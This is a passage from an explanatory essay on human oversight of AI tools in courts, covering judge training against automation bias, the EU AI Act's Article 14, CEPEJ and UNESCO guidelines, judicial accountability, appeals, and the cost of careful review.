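Individual judges should also be able to refuse help. CEPEJ says that they should keep the right to opt out of AI suggestions, and that courts should be able to return to their earlier systems. Yet it also says judges shouldn't have to activate the system themselves, so a judge who wants to work without it may have to actively opt out. The right could become worthless if a government employed fewer judges because AI had made them faster, since anyone who opted out would soon fall behind.

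### Training

Many people in the justice system use AI without preparation. In a 2024 UNESCO survey cited in HackerNoon's *Courts Are Drowning in Cases*, 44% of respondents had used AI tools in their work, but only 9% had received training or information about them. The share with training has probably risen since.

The AI Act covers part of what people overseeing high-risk AI systems need to learn. Its provision on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between the companies that provide the systems and the organizations that use them. Only the court can give judges the time to act on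 a warning that a provider puts on the screen.

Knowing about automation bias probably won't change much by itself. People in the experiments on moral advice often couldn't tell that the advice had influenced them, so a judge may still not recognize the bias in the ruling she is writing. Training would do more if judges worked through invented case files in which some of the machine's answers were wrong and then learned which errors they had missed. This would show them where they tend to trust the machine too much.

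CEPEJ also describes a "bubble effect", in which a system's summaries impress a judge so much that she stops reading the original documents and searching case-law databases herself. It wants judges to take a critical, even dissenting, attitude to AI proposals. The Pakistani trial suggests that a short course can affect what judges ask a machine to do, but a court that records only attendance will not learn whether anyone became more critical.

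### A named person who can be appealed against

If a judge's name is on a ruling, the parties know who must answer for it. In October 2026 Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, issued a position statement on judges' responsibility for AI output. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), the statement requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, and holds that judge fully accountable. Under Quebec's guidelines, judges also can't blame the tool for an error.

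UNESCO's guidelines for courts, published in December 2025, take a similar position. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* reports that they put human judgement at the centre of judicial decisions and call for transparency, auditability and meaningful human oversight. Colombia's ruling T-323 had already distinguished assisting a judge from replacing one, and the country's judicial council worked with UNESCO on its own guidelines, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*.

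Birss used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. He said he had been about to do the task anyway, knew the answer and could recognize an acceptable version of it. A judge in that position can easily justify taking responsibility for the output, but this is much harder for a judge who asks the machine because she doesn't know the answer, since she may not recognize a bad one.

Appeals guard against mistakes by both the judge and the machine. CEPEJ requires human review of AI-assisted decisions and specific ways to challenge them. It also wants the state to compensate people harmed by AI errors. Compensation matters to people who have lost money, but it doesn't explain why they lost their case.

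The right to appeal becomes a formality if people can't afford to use it, or if the appeal judge consults the same model and gets the same mistaken answer. A court could send a random sample of rulings for review at public expense, so that a tenant with a small claim would have some chance of a second reading even if she couldn't pay for one. To reduce the risk of repeating the model's mistake, it could also have appeal judges read the file before they see any AI output.

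### Oversight on paper

A judge who approves whatever the machine proposes can meet all these rules. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to disregard or override a system's output. A judge who never does so has the same legal power as one who considers doing so in every case, and their files may look identical. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* quotes a complaint that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea".

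The share of drafts a judge approves says little about how carefully she reads them. Suppose a machine writes 100 drafts, of which 95 reach the right result, and rejecting a draft always reverses the result:

| How the judge reviews the drafts | Approved | Right results |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100 | 95 |
| Rejects four, and is right about three | 96 | 97 |
| Rejects four at random | 96 | about 91 |

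The careful judge and the random one have the same approval rate, and the judge who reads nothing does better than the random one, so requiring a set number of rejections could make decisions worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials. They were wrong to do so in 20.8% of all trials and right in 9.7%.

A better check is to test reviewers with invented cases whose drafts contain known errors. A court could also ask judges for the same short explanation whether they agree or disagree with the machine. This would respect CEPEJ's principle that judges must not have to justify departing from the machine's proposals, since such a duty would make agreement the easy option. It would work best if judges had to cite something in the file that the machine's draft didn't mention.

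When an AI system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, the Act generally requires at least two competent people to verify the identification separately before anyone acts on it. Two judges reading every draft would catch more errors than one, provided neither relied on the other to read carefully, but the total time spent on review would nearly double.

The main drawback of all these remedies is the time they take. If JudgeGPT really enabled judges to resolve about 153 cases a month instead of 115, and they worked 160 hours a month, each case took a little over an hour. Spending ten more minutes on each one to write down a first view would reduce the total to about 132, losing more than half of the gain. Doing this in a random fifth of cases would reduce it only to about 148. The court would then know how often judges changed their minds in those cases, and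 could extend the requirement if the results were worrying.

People waiting for a decision would bear most of this burden. More than 79,600 criminal cases were waiting in England and Wales at the end of 2025, according to HackerNoon, and a defendant in custody may prefer a hurried ruling this month to a careful one next year. The case for full review is strongest where a mistake would be grave or hard to reverse. It is weaker for a dispute over a $600 deposit, where the only realistic alternative to a quick decision may be no decision.

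A court that can't afford real review of small claims could tell a tenant that a machine had produced the decision and offer her a free hearing before a judge if she objected. CEPEJ's ban on total automation of judicial decisions seems to rule this out, and many tenants would never ask for the hearing. But a judge who signs the decision without reading the file satisfies the rule and leaves the tenant worse off, because she believes that somebody has already considered her case.
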